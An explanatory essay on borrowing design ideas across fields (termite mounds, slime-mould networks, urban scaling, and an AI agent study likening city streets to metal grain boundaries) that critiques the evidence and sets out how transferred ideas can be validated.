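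Turner's explanation is now disputed too, and there may be no single termite mechanism to copy. A later team, which included Turner and Soar, measured airflow inside 30 mounds of an African species. They found that the sun heats different parts of the mound in turn, driving a current that reverses twice a day, and that neither wind nor the colony's heat played a role. *Termite mound architecture and climate control* (Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most widely accepted mechanism, but adds that scientists still do not fully understand how mounds control their climate. For one Asian species, *Bi-layered architecture facilitates high strength and ventilation in nest mounds* (Zachariah, Singh and colleagues, 2020) concluded that wind provides adequate ventilation. *Learning from Nature*, a review of ventilation in animal homes, still attributes the airflow in closed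 mounds without chimneys to the colony's heat.

Part of the dispute is about the word "regulate", because a heap of soil steadies its own temperature somewhat even without termites. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues report that nest temperatures vary by no more than 4°C over a day, while the air outside can vary by 20°C. In one comparison, the temperature varied by 2.5°C in large mounds and 6°C in small ones, as one would expect from the square-cube law.

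The building worked despite the doubtful theory behind it because warm air rises in a tall chimney whether or not termites make use of it, and concrete stores heat. Pearce and the engineering firm Arup also designed for Harare's climate and the building's size, and they added features the mound lacked, including powerful fans. Turner credits much of the success to these fans and the large heat-storage blocks they cool at night.

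Air would flow differently through a faithful copy of the mound enlarged to the size of a building. In the African mounds, air moves at up to 6 cm per second through channels 3 to 25 mm wide. That gives a Reynolds number of about 100 at most, so the flow is smooth. In a ventilation duct half a metre wide, with air moving at 2 metres per second, the number would be about 67,000 and the flow would be turbulent. The biologist Guy Theraulaz told ASME that a mechanism found at the scale of termites "has to be adapted". Soar, however, told the trade magazine Building that houses with termite-like channels in their walls would breathe without electricity and would not be "affected by scale". This could be true of the channels if builders kept them at termite size, but it is harder to believe of a whole house, because gases take four times as long to diffuse twice as far.

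Although a false claim about the source can lead to a design that works, a sound analogy can fail when the scale changes. In the 1760s, James Watt was asked to repair a small working model of a Newcomen steam engine, an early engine that pumped water out of mines. The model had the same parts as the full-sized engine, in the same relations, but it ran badly. Its small cylinder had far more surface area relative to its volume, so it lost too much heat.

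For a design agent, checking the source literature is therefore a separate job from checking the design. Rejecting Pearce's idea because of Turner's measurements would have prevented a good building. An agent that approved the model engine because every relation matched would have been wrong about how it ran.

### The slime mould and the Tokyo railways

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single large cell that spreads out in search of food and then shrinks to a network of tubes connecting the food it has found. In *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design* (2010), Tero, Takagi and colleagues laid out 36 pieces of food in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo and let the slime mould grow from Tokyo's position. In some runs they lit the areas that stood for mountains and water, because the organism avoids bright light.

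The researchers compared the results with the actual railways on three measures. Two are ratios to the shortest possible network that connects every city. Because these ratios have no units, a network in a dish can be compared directly with one that covers a region.

| Measure | Tokyo railways | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length, relative to the shortest network | 1.8 | 1.75 on average |
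| Average travel distance, relative to the shortest network | 0.85 | 0.85 on average |
| Share of single-link failures that cut off part of the network | 4% | 14% with light, 20% without |

The slime mould matched the railways on cost and travel distance but was clearly more fragile.

Tero and colleagues then wrote a mathematical model of the process. It treats each tube as a pipe in which fluid flows smoothly, and updates the pipe with a simple rule:

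change in conductivity = f(flow) − conductivity

Here, conductivity is how easily fluid passes through the tube, and f is a function that rises with the flow and then levels off. Tubes with heavy flow grow while the rest shrink away. Repeating the rule with randomly chosen pairs of cities turns a fine mesh into a sparse network.

The rule of strengthening the links that get used and removing the rest carries over from the tubes to trains, but the physics of the tubes does not. In smooth flow, a pipe twice as wide carries 16 times as much fluid at the same pressure, whereas doubling the tracks on a railway does not increase its capacity nearly that much. The rule concerns networks rather than fluids, so it has a better chance of surviving the change of size than the termite's channels do.

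There is less evidence that the slime-mould model is a good planning tool. Tero and colleagues chose values for two of its parameters that made its networks closely resemble Tokyo's railways, so the resemblance is partly a fit to a known answer. With other values, the model's networks offered more protection from a single failure for their total length than either the railways or the slime mould. But Tero and colleagues point out that the extra length of the real networks may protect them against several failures at once, which their measure ignores. A planner who looked only at the score would miss this mismatch of objectives. The study also covers only one region, whose railways already existed, and the model leaves out land prices, timetables and passengers who change their plans.

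### Urban scaling and Kleiber's law

Large animals use less energy for their weight than small ones. Kleiber's law puts an animal's metabolic rate at roughly its mass to the power of 3/4, so a cat with 100 times the mass of a mouse uses only about 32 times the energy. In 2007, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues proposed that cities follow laws of the same form:

Y = Y₀ × N^β

In the equation Y = Y₀N^β, Y is an urban quantity such as total income, N is the city's population, Y₀ is a constant for a given year, and β is the scaling exponent. In data from the United States, Germany and China, urban quantities fall into three groups. Infrastructure such as road surface has an exponent below 1, household needs such as housing have one close to 1, and products of social contact such as income and patents have one above 1. An exponent of 1.15 for income would mean that a city with twice the population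 has about 11% more income per person.

Even the analogy's proponents did not consider it exact. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* explains that the pace of life slows in larger animals but quickens in larger cities, where people walk faster. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, also made a practical argument for the idea, that ranking cities by income or crime per person mixes the general effect of size with what is particular to each city.

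Unlike an animal, a city has no skin to mark its boundary, so someone has to decide where it ends. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) tested how much this decision matters in England and Wales. They joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, then added the places from which at least a chosen share of people commuted in. By varying these thresholds and the minimum size of a city, they produced more than 20,000 versions of the urban map.

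Most quantities, including total income, rose in simple proportion to population however the researchers drew the boundaries. Patents rose faster than population among places with more than 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000 people the data were compatible with simple proportion. The places with the most patents for their size were centres of education and technology such as Cambridge, not the largest cities. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) calls this kind of sensitivity a serious problem, because whether an exponent is above or below 1 should not depend strongly on how one defines a city. The choice of statistical method can also change the estimated exponent, according to *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), a review of the field.

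A deeper objection is that most studies compare many cities in one year, while a planner wants to know what will happen to one city as it grows. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, looked at the built-up area of 19 cities in both ways. Across the cities, area rose with population to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. Within each city, it rose roughly in proportion to population, although in some the rate changed. A planner using an exponent of 0.6 would expect a city that doubled its population to need 52% more land, but it would need 100% more if its area grew in proportion to its population.

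Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, found a similar gap for personal income in 381 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. The exponent was 1.071 across cities but 1.013 within them, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. One likely reason is that productive people and businesses move to large cities, which makes those cities richer without their size being the cause. Data from a single year cannot separate these explanations. Kirkley calculates that even with all 381 areas, telling apart theories whose exponents differ by 0.05 would take about two decades of records.

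The within-city figures depend on the method. For wages, Marquis and Barthelemy found an average exponent of 4 to 5 within US cities, far above Kirkley's figure for income. Much of the difference is probably because Kirkley first removed national trends from the data. Wages rise over the decades even in a city that isn't growing.

Marquis and Barthelemy think that Kleiber's law is easier to interpret because animals of different sizes share similar biological constraints, such as the need to move energy through the body. Cities have different histories, laws and terrain, so a small city is not an early stage of a large one. Even Kleiber's law is not entirely uniform across mammals. In Kirkley's analysis, different orders had different baseline metabolic rates, and a single baseline fit the data less well.

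An agent can easily lose these conditions when it borrows from the literature. A knowledge graph might store the 2007 finding as "population increases income per person", without recording where the city boundaries lay or whether anyone had followed a city over time. An agent that wanted to use a law of grain growth in metals for streets could lose that law's conditions in the same way. Marquis and Barthelemy describe human researchers making this mistake, in a study that used exponents from comparisons between cities to forecast future greenhouse-gas emissions.

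## What did agents find when they compared city streets with grain boundaries?

The agents found that a few concepts about city streets are connected in much the same pattern as a few concepts about the inner structure of metals. They did not show that streets and metals develop by the same process, and maps of real cities suggest that the two develop differently.

A metal is made of many small crystals, called grains, which meet at grain boundaries. When the metal is hot, the boundaries move, and some grains grow while others shrink and vanish. In cross-section, the pattern looks a little like a street map, with grains as the blocks and boundaries as the streets. Wang and colleagues wanted to see whether agents could make this resemblance precise enough to test.

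### How ScienceClaw + Infinite works

The agents worked in a system with two parts, ScienceClaw and Infinite. ScienceClaw provides the agents and more than 300 tools for tasks such as searching papers, running statistical tests and analysing crystal structures. Infinite is a website where the agents publish their findings and people or other agents can respond. Each agent has a profile that sets its interests and preferred tools, so two agents with the same question tend to approach it differently. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models might avoid some of the errors described below.

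In place of a central planner, the software ranks the agents' open requests for data with a formula:

priority = 2 × novelty + centrality + 0.5 × depth + 0.2 × age

Novelty is 1 for a request that nobody has answered and falls to a third after two answers. Centrality counts similar requests, so it is 5 if five agents want the same data. Depth is the number of earlier steps behind the request, and the age term grows slowly with waiting time so that old requests still get a turn. No agent may answer its own request. The formula favours data that many agents want but has no term for data that could prove an earlier result wrong.

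Each time an agent runs a tool, ScienceClaw saves the output in a permanent file with the time, the names of the agent and the tool, and the identifiers of any earlier results that went into it. It also saves a hash, a short code calculated from the output that would no longer match if someone altered the output. Together, these files form a provenance record that links each result to the tool, inputs and earlier results that produced it. A reader can trace a published number back through the identifiers to the first tool. However, the full outputs stay on the agents' own machines, and Infinite receives only a summary of each file.

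The street study used 23 tools and produced 52 results, 25 of which combined earlier results. Wang and colleagues mention eight agents in their text but nine in a table. No human redirected the work.

### From 18 papers to a grammar

The agents began by reviewing the literature and found 18 relevant papers, some about the physics of cities and the rest about materials. No paper in either group cited one in the other. From these papers the agents extracted 33 concepts for each field, and drew nine links between the fields and 28 within them. They matched a block with a grain, a street with a boundary, and a street junction with a triple junction, where three grains meet. They matched infill (new development within the existing city) with the advance of a growing grain or with coarsening, in which a metal ends up with fewer, larger grains. Two urban concepts, "assemblage" and "cyborg-urban",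 had no counterpart.

The agents then reduced each field to a network of seven concepts. In both networks, the concepts had 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 links. The networks also had the same Weisfeiler–Leman hash, a fingerprint that networks with identical structure always share. Statistical tests detected no difference between them. Wang and colleagues consider these the study's strongest results, but add that tests on seven concepts have little power to detect a difference.

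Next, the agents looked for a common growth law. They used values from various papers to assemble 60 data points, each relating a rate of urban infill to the speed of a grain boundary. They then put the data on a common scale. A power law with an exponent of 1.25 ± 0.08 accounted for 71% of the variation (R² = 0.71). A straight line accounted for 68%, with a p-value of 0.002. Another calculation gave an 82% probability that the urban and grain exponents differ by less than 0.5.

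The last product was a grammar of six rules that was meant to describe both kinds of growth.

| Letter | Meaning in a city | Meaning in a metal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Founding settlement | Site where a grain forms | G[+I]G[−I]B |
| G | Expanding edge | Moving grain boundary | F[+B]F[−B]G |
| B | District edge | Boundary between phases | F[+I]F[−I]B |
| I | Infill | Coarsening within a grain | F[+J]F[−J]I |
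| J | Street intersection | Triple junction | F[+C]F[−C]J |
| C | Consolidation | Coarsening driven by curvature | F[+G]F[−G]C |

A program starts with S, replaces every letter according to its rule, and repeats this several times before drawing the result. F draws a line, the plus and minus signs turn the pen by 27.5°, and a closing bracket returns the pen to where it was at the matching opening bracket. Wang and colleagues report that the drawing grows from 3 segments after one step to 805 after five steps.

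Critic agents then objected that cities and metals have different objectives, that they change over very different periods, and that the map of concepts doesn't work without one central match.

Wang and colleagues accept these limits. They conclude that the study supports "a constrained formal analogy", not a mathematical equivalence, and that it does not imply shared governing equations. They see its value in turning an intuitive comparison into something others can inspect and try to refute. In their launch announcement, they made the bolder claim that the agents were "already solving real scientific problems of consequence", including a "formal bridge" between two fields with no citation overlap. The agents had checked the citations of only 18 papers, which is too few to establish that two whole fields have no citation overlap.

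### Checking the printed results

Some of the printed numbers can't be right, or at least need an explanation.

Every link in a network has two ends and adds two to the sum of the degrees, so the sum must be even. Here, 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 is 15, so no ordinary network of seven concepts can have these degrees. The explanation may be innocent, such as a misprinted digit or a link to a concept outside the seven that was counted at only one end. The two networks could still match once someone corrects the list. The provenance record should help, because anyone with the stored networks could quickly count the links.

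Even a perfect match would be weak evidence. With only seven values in each group, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test the agents used can detect a difference at the usual 5% level only if the groups hardly overlap. For example, six of the seven urban concepts would have to score below every grain concept. The agents also chose which concepts to keep with the analogy already in mind. The match would be stronger evidence if separate agents had drawn each network without knowing about the other field.

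The analogy also leaves out more than the two concepts listed as unmatched. Its nine links can reach at most nine of the 33 urban concepts, so at least 24 have no direct link to the other field. The two listed concepts were presumably left over from a shorter list.

The p-value of 0.002 for the straight-line fit is surprisingly high and makes the result look weaker than it should. With 60 independent points, one predictor and an R² of 0.68, the standard test gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁵. It would give 0.002 with about 11 points. The agents may have used another method, such as shuffling the data 499 times, which can't give a p-value below 0.002. They may also have allowed for several points coming from the same paper. The ± 0.08 on the power-law exponent suggests the dataset was larger than 11 points. If it is a standard error from an ordinary fit, 11 points would have given about ± 0.27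 and 60 points about ± 0.10.

A more basic problem is that each of the 60 points pairs a city's infill rate with a grain boundary's speed, and no grain boundary belongs to a particular city. Someone has to choose the pairs, and that choice can create the correlation. Two unrelated lists of 60 random numbers will correlate almost perfectly if you sort both from smallest to largest and pair them off. Unless the agents had a reason for their pairing that didn't depend on the values, we can learn nothing about cities or metals from the fit.

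The agents also tested whether their data followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. The data did not (p = 0.0017). Wang and colleagues call this result consistent with a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are relatively common. But data that are evenly spread or form two separate clusters can also fail the test without having a heavy tail.

The 0.5 margin for comparing exponents is also generous. A gap of only 0.4 can badly mislead a planner, as with the built-up area of cities.

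The grammar has a different weakness, which is that its growth comes from a template its rules share and not from anything the agents learned about streets or grains. Apart from the rule for S, every rule turns a letter X into F[+Y]F[−Y]X. Each letter produces two lines and three letters that will grow again, so after the first few steps the drawing roughly triples each time, whatever the letters stand for. If every letter draws a segment, the rules give 5, 25, 85, 265 and 805 segments. The printed 805 is therefore correct, but the first figure should be 5, not 3. Three letters in the first rule are outside the brackets, so perhaps the agents counted only those.

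Grammars of this kind draw plants well because the brackets create branches. City blocks and grains, however, are closed cells, and no rule here joins the end of one branch to another line, so a closed cell can form only where lines happen to cross. The drawing also only gains lines, whereas a coarsening metal loses boundaries.

### Do city blocks behave like grains?

A discriminating test is one whose result would differ depending on whether the analogy holds. The von Neumann–Mullins law, which John von Neumann and William Mullins worked out in the 1950s, suggests a good one. Henseler, Herrmann and colleagues (2008), in *A Kinetic Model for Grain Growth*, set out its assumptions for a flat network of grains. All boundaries have the same energy and mobility. They move towards the inside of their own curve, faster where they curve more sharply, and they always meet in threes, at angles of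 120°. The area a of a grain with n sides then changes at the rate

da/dt = (π/3) × M × σ × (n − 6)

where M is the mobility of the boundaries and σ is their surface tension.

The number six comes from geometry. If you walked all the way round a grain, you would turn through 360°. You would turn by 60° at each 120° corner, so six corners account for the whole 360°. The sides then have no overall curve, and the grain keeps its area. A grain with fewer corners needs sides that bulge outwards to make up the rest of the turn. Bulging sides move inwards, so the grain shrinks. With more than six corners, the sides curve the other way and the grain grows.

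The grain's size does not appear in the formula, so a large four-sided grain loses area exactly as fast as a small one. The small one therefore vanishes first, and two junctions and three boundaries disappear with it. Over time the metal has fewer grains, and they are larger on average.

If streets followed the same process, blocks with fewer than six sides would shrink and vanish, starting with the smallest, and the number of blocks would fall. Otherwise, blocks should mostly persist or split. To test this properly, an agent would match blocks across maps from different dates, count their sides, and record which ones vanished, merged, survived or split. It would have to count one side for each neighbouring block, as metallurgists do with grains, so a rectangular block with a side street ending at one edge would have five sides.

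I know of no published version of exactly this test, but historical studies of streets already point to the answer.

*The effects of block size and form in North American and Australian city centres* (Siksna, 1997) traces twelve city centres from their founding plans to the late twentieth century. Layouts with small or medium-sized original blocks, up to 20,000 square metres, stayed intact. Larger blocks were split as people added streets and alleys. Each of Adelaide's original blocks now contains four or five smaller ones, and each of Perth's contains two or three. If city blocks behaved like grains, the small four-sided blocks of Portland and Seattle should have been the first to vanish, but they have hardly changed.

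Surveyors had laid out most of those centres as grids, so the founding plan might explain why the blocks lasted. The Groane area north of Milan had no such plan. *Elementary processes governing the evolution of road networks* (Strano, Nicosia and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the area's roads at seven dates between 1833 and 2007. The number of junctions rose from 255 to more than 5,000 as new roads divided the large areas of land between the old ones. The old roads lasted, and more than 90 of the 100 most central road segments in 2007 already existed in 1833.

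The junctions in Groane also changed in the wrong direction. In a metal, a point where four grains meet is unstable and immediately splits into two triple junctions. In Groane, the share of four-way crossings rose from 11% to 15.5%. This matters because the law cannot hold in a perfect grid, where every block has four sides. Every block would have to shrink at once, which is impossible if the blocks fill the city.

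Paris is the hardest case for the idea that blocks persist, because Baron Haussmann's rebuilding in the nineteenth century destroyed about 28,000 houses and cut new avenues through old blocks. In *Self-organization versus top-down planning in the evolution of a city*, Barthelemy, Bordin and colleagues (2013) compared maps of the area that the city covered in 1789 and found that the number of junctions doubled from about 3,000 to about 6,000 between 1836 and 1888. Each junction joined roughly three streets throughout, so the number of blocks must have about doubled too, despite the demolition, and the average block must have lost around half its area. The network has been stable since.

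The likely reason is that boundaries raise a metal's energy, so the metal tends to lose them, while streets give access to land, so a growing city adds them. The agents matched infill with coarsening, but these processes run in opposite directions. Their critics came close to this point when they raised an objection about objectives, but the published account does not develop it. Cracks in drying mud may be a better comparison, because new cracks divide the existing pieces and the old cracks remain.

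The law also has limits. Qiu, Srolovitz and colleagues (2024), in *Why Grain Growth is Not Curvature Flow*, simulated samples of 1,000 grains with and without the shearing that accompanies moving boundaries in real crystals. Almost every grain obeyed the law without shearing, but with shearing, the number of sides poorly predicted how any one grain would behave, and some boundaries moved opposite to the direction expected from their curvature. An experiment on strontium titanate, a ceramic, showed a similarly wide scatter in grain behavior.

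A few surviving four-sided blocks would therefore prove little, since some four-sided grains might also survive for a while. But in the simulations with shearing, grains with few sides still tended to shrink, and the average grain still grew, about 50% faster than without shearing. The overall trend is a safer test, and it clearly differs between cities and metals. City authorities do sometimes close streets and merge blocks, so the average block in a particular district could still grow.

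### From cricket wings to six simulated shapes

In another investigation in the same system, ten agents compared 39 things that resonate or have some kind of rhythm: 10 biological structures, 14 engineered materials, 7 musical instruments and 8 Bach chorales. They scored each one on six features, such as how much it behaves like a stretched membrane and how regularly its structure repeats. Then they plotted the results on two axes that captured 88.6% of the variation.

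The map had an empty region close to the ribbed part of a cricket's wing that produces its song. The nearest engineered material was about 12 times as far from that region as the wing was. Unlike some insect organs, none of the 14 materials was both strongly membrane-like and built with many levels of structure. The agents proposed filling the gap with a ribbed membrane designed to vibrate at 2,000 to 8,000 Hz.

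Two other agents turned the proposal into six 3D shapes and tested them by finite-element simulation. An earlier, simpler model, which treated the ribbed membrane as a flat plate, had put the lowest frequency at 1,968 Hz, just below the target range. The 3D simulation of the best shape gave 2,116 Hz, within the range, because it included the extra stiffness of the ribs and frame. That shape had nine ways of vibrating within the range, or 1.5 per 1,000 Hz, similar to published measurements of cricket wings.

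The link to Bach is much less convincing. Wang and colleagues report that repetitive, scale-like motifs in the chorales correspond to regular spacing in engineered materials. Their example is the interval sequence −4, −12, +10, +7, presumably in semitones, but these are leaps rather than steps of a scale, and no interval repeats. The design may not have needed Bach, since the gap lay next to the cricket wing and the ribs came from crickets and cicadas.

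Nobody has built the design, although Wang and colleagues describe it as validated. The simulation left the membrane floating freely, but a working filter would need a mount, and holding its edges in place would change the frequencies at which it vibrates. The simulation also calculated how the shape vibrates but not how much sound it would block as an acoustic filter. Testing a printed sample with a loudspeaker and a microphone could settle both questions.

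## How can a transferred idea be validated?

Someone who borrows a design idea from another field may be making three claims: that the analogy is true, that it is useful for finding ideas, and that the resulting design works. An analogy is true if the source and target share the relations mapped between them. It is useful if it leads people to good ideas they would otherwise have missed or found more slowly. These claims need different evidence because each can hold without the others. Eastgate, for example, works even though the theory of termite mounds behind it is doubtful. Watt's model engine ran badly, although the analogy was sound.

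| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The analogy is true | Measurements in both fields show the same relations, and rival analogies fit less well | A design that works, or a convincing explanation |
| The analogy is useful | People or agents who use it find more good designs for the same effort | High novelty scores, or a single success |
| The design works | It meets its requirements in realistic tests and in use | A true analogy, or a simulation that leaves out relevant physics |

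A sensible testing sequence starts with the steps that take the least effort. The designer writes down the mapping, compares it with random and rival mappings, removes its links one at a time, and chooses in advance a test that can distinguish it from its rivals. Simulation, physical testing and monitoring in use come later.

The carbon-fibre panel based on the mantis shrimp's club is an example of a transferred idea. Its designer hopes that rotating each sheet of fibres relative to the one below will deflect cracks, so that the panel absorbs more energy in an impact. The figures for this panel are illustrative.

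### Write down the mapping and its mismatches

The designer lists the objects, relations and causes that should carry over, then all the known mismatches. For example, the shrimp replaces its club when it moults, but the panel has to last for years. Writing this down takes perhaps an hour and can expose a contradiction before anyone pays for a test, but it can't show that the relations hold.

A language model can do some of the screening, as in the last step of Wang and Luan's filter. But Wang and Luan have not yet compared the model's rejections with human grading, so nobody knows how many good analogies it rejected.

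The list should also include the possibility that the borrowed feature does nothing, because a language model probably won't suggest it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 models and AI research systems propose hypotheses based on recent papers. Scientists seldom predict that something will have no effect, and every model did so even less often.

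### Compare it with random and rival mappings

People can find resemblances between almost any two things, so a match means little until someone knows how often meaningless comparisons would match equally well. The agents that compared streets with grain boundaries could have repeated their procedure on arbitrary pairs of fields. If half of those pairs had also produced matching networks of seven concepts, the match between streets and grain boundaries would have been unremarkable. The agents could also have compared streets with a rival source, such as cracks in drying mud.

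*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes scientific reports. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, ran this kind of null comparison on three of the system's hypotheses about radiation biology, checking whether randomly chosen genes would do just as well.

One hypothesis was that the activity of two genes before irradiation predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond. For one of them, CDO1, the correlation was 0.70 across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of 10,000 random genes matched it. For the other, 34% of random genes did at least as well. A second hypothesis was that 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return. These genes ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets of 12, but 37% of the random sets had at least as large an effect on the estimated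 risk. Kosmos had probably found a real signal in these 12 genes, though not a very distinctive one.

A good null comparison for the panel is a second panel made from the same sheets at the same angles, but stacked in a shuffled order. If it absorbs as much energy as the twisted panel, the gradual rotation isn't what helps. A rival design would be the ordinary stack, with each sheet at right angles to the next.

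The result of this comparison depends on whether the random alternatives are fair. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their random gene sets treat genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway are not independent. Outperforming random alternatives also doesn't explain the effect.

### Remove one link at a time

To find out why the twisted panel does better, the designer can block one step in the proposed mechanism. Stitching the sheets together with thread makes it harder for a crack to spread between them. If the twisted panel, once stitched, loses its advantage over a stitched panel with shuffled sheets, the path of the crack probably matters. If the advantage remains, something else is likely responsible.

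*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a research system that had matched test results for the whole system but not for every component, so the paper draws conclusions only about the full system's performance. Similarly, a good design from an agent that uses analogies is weak evidence that the analogies helped, unless the same agent does worse without them or with scrambled ones.

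Removal tests have two weaknesses. They rarely change only one thing. Removing the stitches, for example, also weakens the panel. They can also miss features that back each other up. If either of two features is enough to stop a crack, removing only one makes no difference.

### Fix a discriminating test in advance

For the panel, the designer could slice through a damaged sample to test whether the twist steers cracks. If it does, the crack should turn from sheet to sheet. The designer might also predict that the twisted panel will absorb at least 20% more energy than the shuffled one. If the twisted panel is tougher but its cracks don't turn, the result would support the design but not the analogy behind it.

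The threshold for success has to be written down before the test, or almost any improvement can count as a success. It should also be clear what each possible result would mean. In one example from Wang and Luan's system, a language model proposed moving an assumption about the atmosphere from one climate model to another. The language model predicted that the error would fall by at least 15%, but counted the idea as refuted only if the error did not fall at all, so a drop of 5% would miss the prediction without refuting the idea.

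Agents often skip this step. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. In each task, an agent is given what a laboratory knew at a certain point, designs experiments within a budget, and reports a conclusion. A second agent supplies the readings, using the laboratory's records and programs fitted to its data. The report is scored against what the laboratory eventually found, and it gets zero if it misses a core point.

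The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45 out of 100, while a route taken from the laboratories' own records averaged 97.8. Wan and Zhu also examined 16 runs in which another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, scored zero on tasks that needed experiments. The most common error, in seven of the runs, was accepting a mechanism without testing it. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters read about 30% low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but it never tested the transfer of a single microlitre, which delivered only about 70% of the sample.

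A larger budget would not have helped much. Only 8 of the model's 21 failed runs had used at least 90% of their budget, and two of those succeeded when it was doubled.

### Why a small sample cannot prove similarity

Suppose the designer breaks three twisted panels and three shuffled ones and finds the same average energy. If individual panels typically vary by 15% around their average, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −34% to +34%, so the twist could still make the panels much better or much worse.

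The remaining Kosmos hypothesis shows the same problem. According to this hypothesis, the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells switch on a protective response after irradiation. In the four cell lines with complete data, Nusrat and Nusrat found a correlation of −0.40. They also found that about 76% of random gene sets had a correlation at least that strong, and they called the hypothesis refuted.

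"Unsupported" would be more accurate. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of those give a rank correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative. Even a perfect correlation would have had a p-value of 0.083, so this test could not have confirmed the hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

To show that two things are similar, a tester must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. For the panels, showing that the energies differ by less than 10% would take about 40 panels of each kind, assuming there is no true difference. The street and grain networks, with seven concepts each, were far too small to show similarity this way.

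### Simulate, build and monitor

A simulation should use the equations of the target field. For the panel, these describe carbon fibres, resin and how sheets separate, not the shrimp. A simulation can rule out a bad design at little expense and test hundreds of rotation angles in a day. It can't reveal a problem caused by something it leaves out. For example, the simple model of the magnesium stent missed a problem caused by crimping because it didn't include crimping.

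A physical test includes everything that affects the sample, even factors the designer did not think of, but it covers only the samples, loads and conditions used in the laboratory. For example, a panel that survives a steel-ball impact test at room temperature may still fail after five wet winters.

Monitoring a product in use can reveal slow damage, unexpected loads and poor repairs, but only after people have started to rely on it. There is often no comparable product without the borrowed feature, which makes it hard to tell whether the feature helped. Monitoring is also better evidence that a design works than that the analogy behind it holds. For example, a panel could last 20 years because its designer made it thick, even if the analogy is wrong.

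### How testing gets harder with scale

The sequence suits a panel because a laboratory can make and break 80 of them, but building 80 office blocks to test termite-inspired ventilation would be impractical.

| Design scale | What a tester can repeat | What is hard to test | Partial substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule or microstructure | Often dozens or hundreds of samples, many of them tested to destruction | Years of use inside a product | Accelerated ageing |
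| Part | Several prototypes, sometimes many | Unusual users, wear, poor maintenance | Fatigue tests, limited trials |
| Building | Components and sometimes a room, but rarely the whole | Occupants, rare storms, all the systems working together | Full-size mock-ups, records from similar buildings |
| City | Small interventions, but not the city | What would have happened under another plan | Natural experiments, staged pilots, back-tests |

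With only one building, a good result could come from the design, a mild summer or unusually careful operators. An owner can switch off the fans for a week to test some links, but can't easily remove the chimneys to test others.

**Prototypes** are most useful for buildings. An engineer could build one full-size office with the proposed heat-storing blocks and test it over a summer. A full-size room avoids the need to match dimensionless numbers in a small model, but it would not show how air moves through a ten-storey building.

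**Natural experiments** use changes that nobody made as a test. If a flood closes one of two similar bridges, planners can see how traffic adapts to a missing link. The comparison is fair only if the places compared would otherwise have changed in similar ways, and planners can't arrange an event to suit the question they want to answer.

**Staged pilots** come closer to a trial. A council with twelve districts could give six of them, chosen at random, a new bus layout a year before the rest, and use the other six for comparison. But twelve is a small sample, and passengers cross district boundaries. The benefits or faults of an idea about networks may also appear only when the whole network is in place.

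**Back-testing** means giving a method only what people knew at a past date and comparing its answer with what happened next. A planner could give the slime-mould model a region's towns in 1950 and see whether it predicts the railways built since. A match would show that the model predicts what planners build, but it wouldn't show that they built the right lines.

A language model may also remember the answer. Wan and Zhu, whose benchmark is a kind of back-test, checked for this in several ways. Without tools, Opus 5.5 recalled the published conclusion for none of the 52 tasks. Two models that were not allowed to run experiments passed none of the tasks. Wan and Zhu also changed the hidden facts of some tasks without changing the starting documents, and the agent's conclusion followed the new facts in eight of the ten cases that could be judged.

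A back-test on a city would need similar controls, but they would be harder to arrange. Language models' training data contains far more about Tokyo's railways than about an obscure laboratory notebook. Wan and Zhu could also extend their records to nearby experiments, with a median error of 2.47% outside the recorded conditions in the three tasks they tested. Cities have no comparable record of rejected plans.

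### Can a language model judge the idea instead?

Because testing is slow, developers often have a language model score ideas before anyone tries them. The evidence so far suggests these scores are a poor substitute for testing, but most of it comes from biology, medicine and machine learning, and involves models older than today's best.

Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists on ideas that AI had generated from the scientists' own papers. None of the three model judges' scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on novelty, feasibility or probability of being true, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The model judges tended to give every idea a fairly good score.

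Training on the scientists' ratings helped a small model, which then picked the idea they considered more novel in 69% of pairs in biology. For comparison, pairs of conference reviewers agreed 61% of the time. But the scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained to imitate them could learn to give lower ratings to ideas from distant fields.

Validation depends more on whether a judge can spot a plan that would not test its own hypothesis. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals with the results removed. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals that reviewers considered unsound. Telling the models to be strict cut that to 19.9%, but it also cut the share of sound proposals they recognised from 91.8% to 36.2%. Twelve researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results,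 and the models approved 64.8% of those the researchers rejected.

When Ho and colleagues deliberately mismatched the hypothesis and the experiments in 100 good proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A model can therefore filter out proposals with gross errors, but its approval is weak evidence that a proposal is good.

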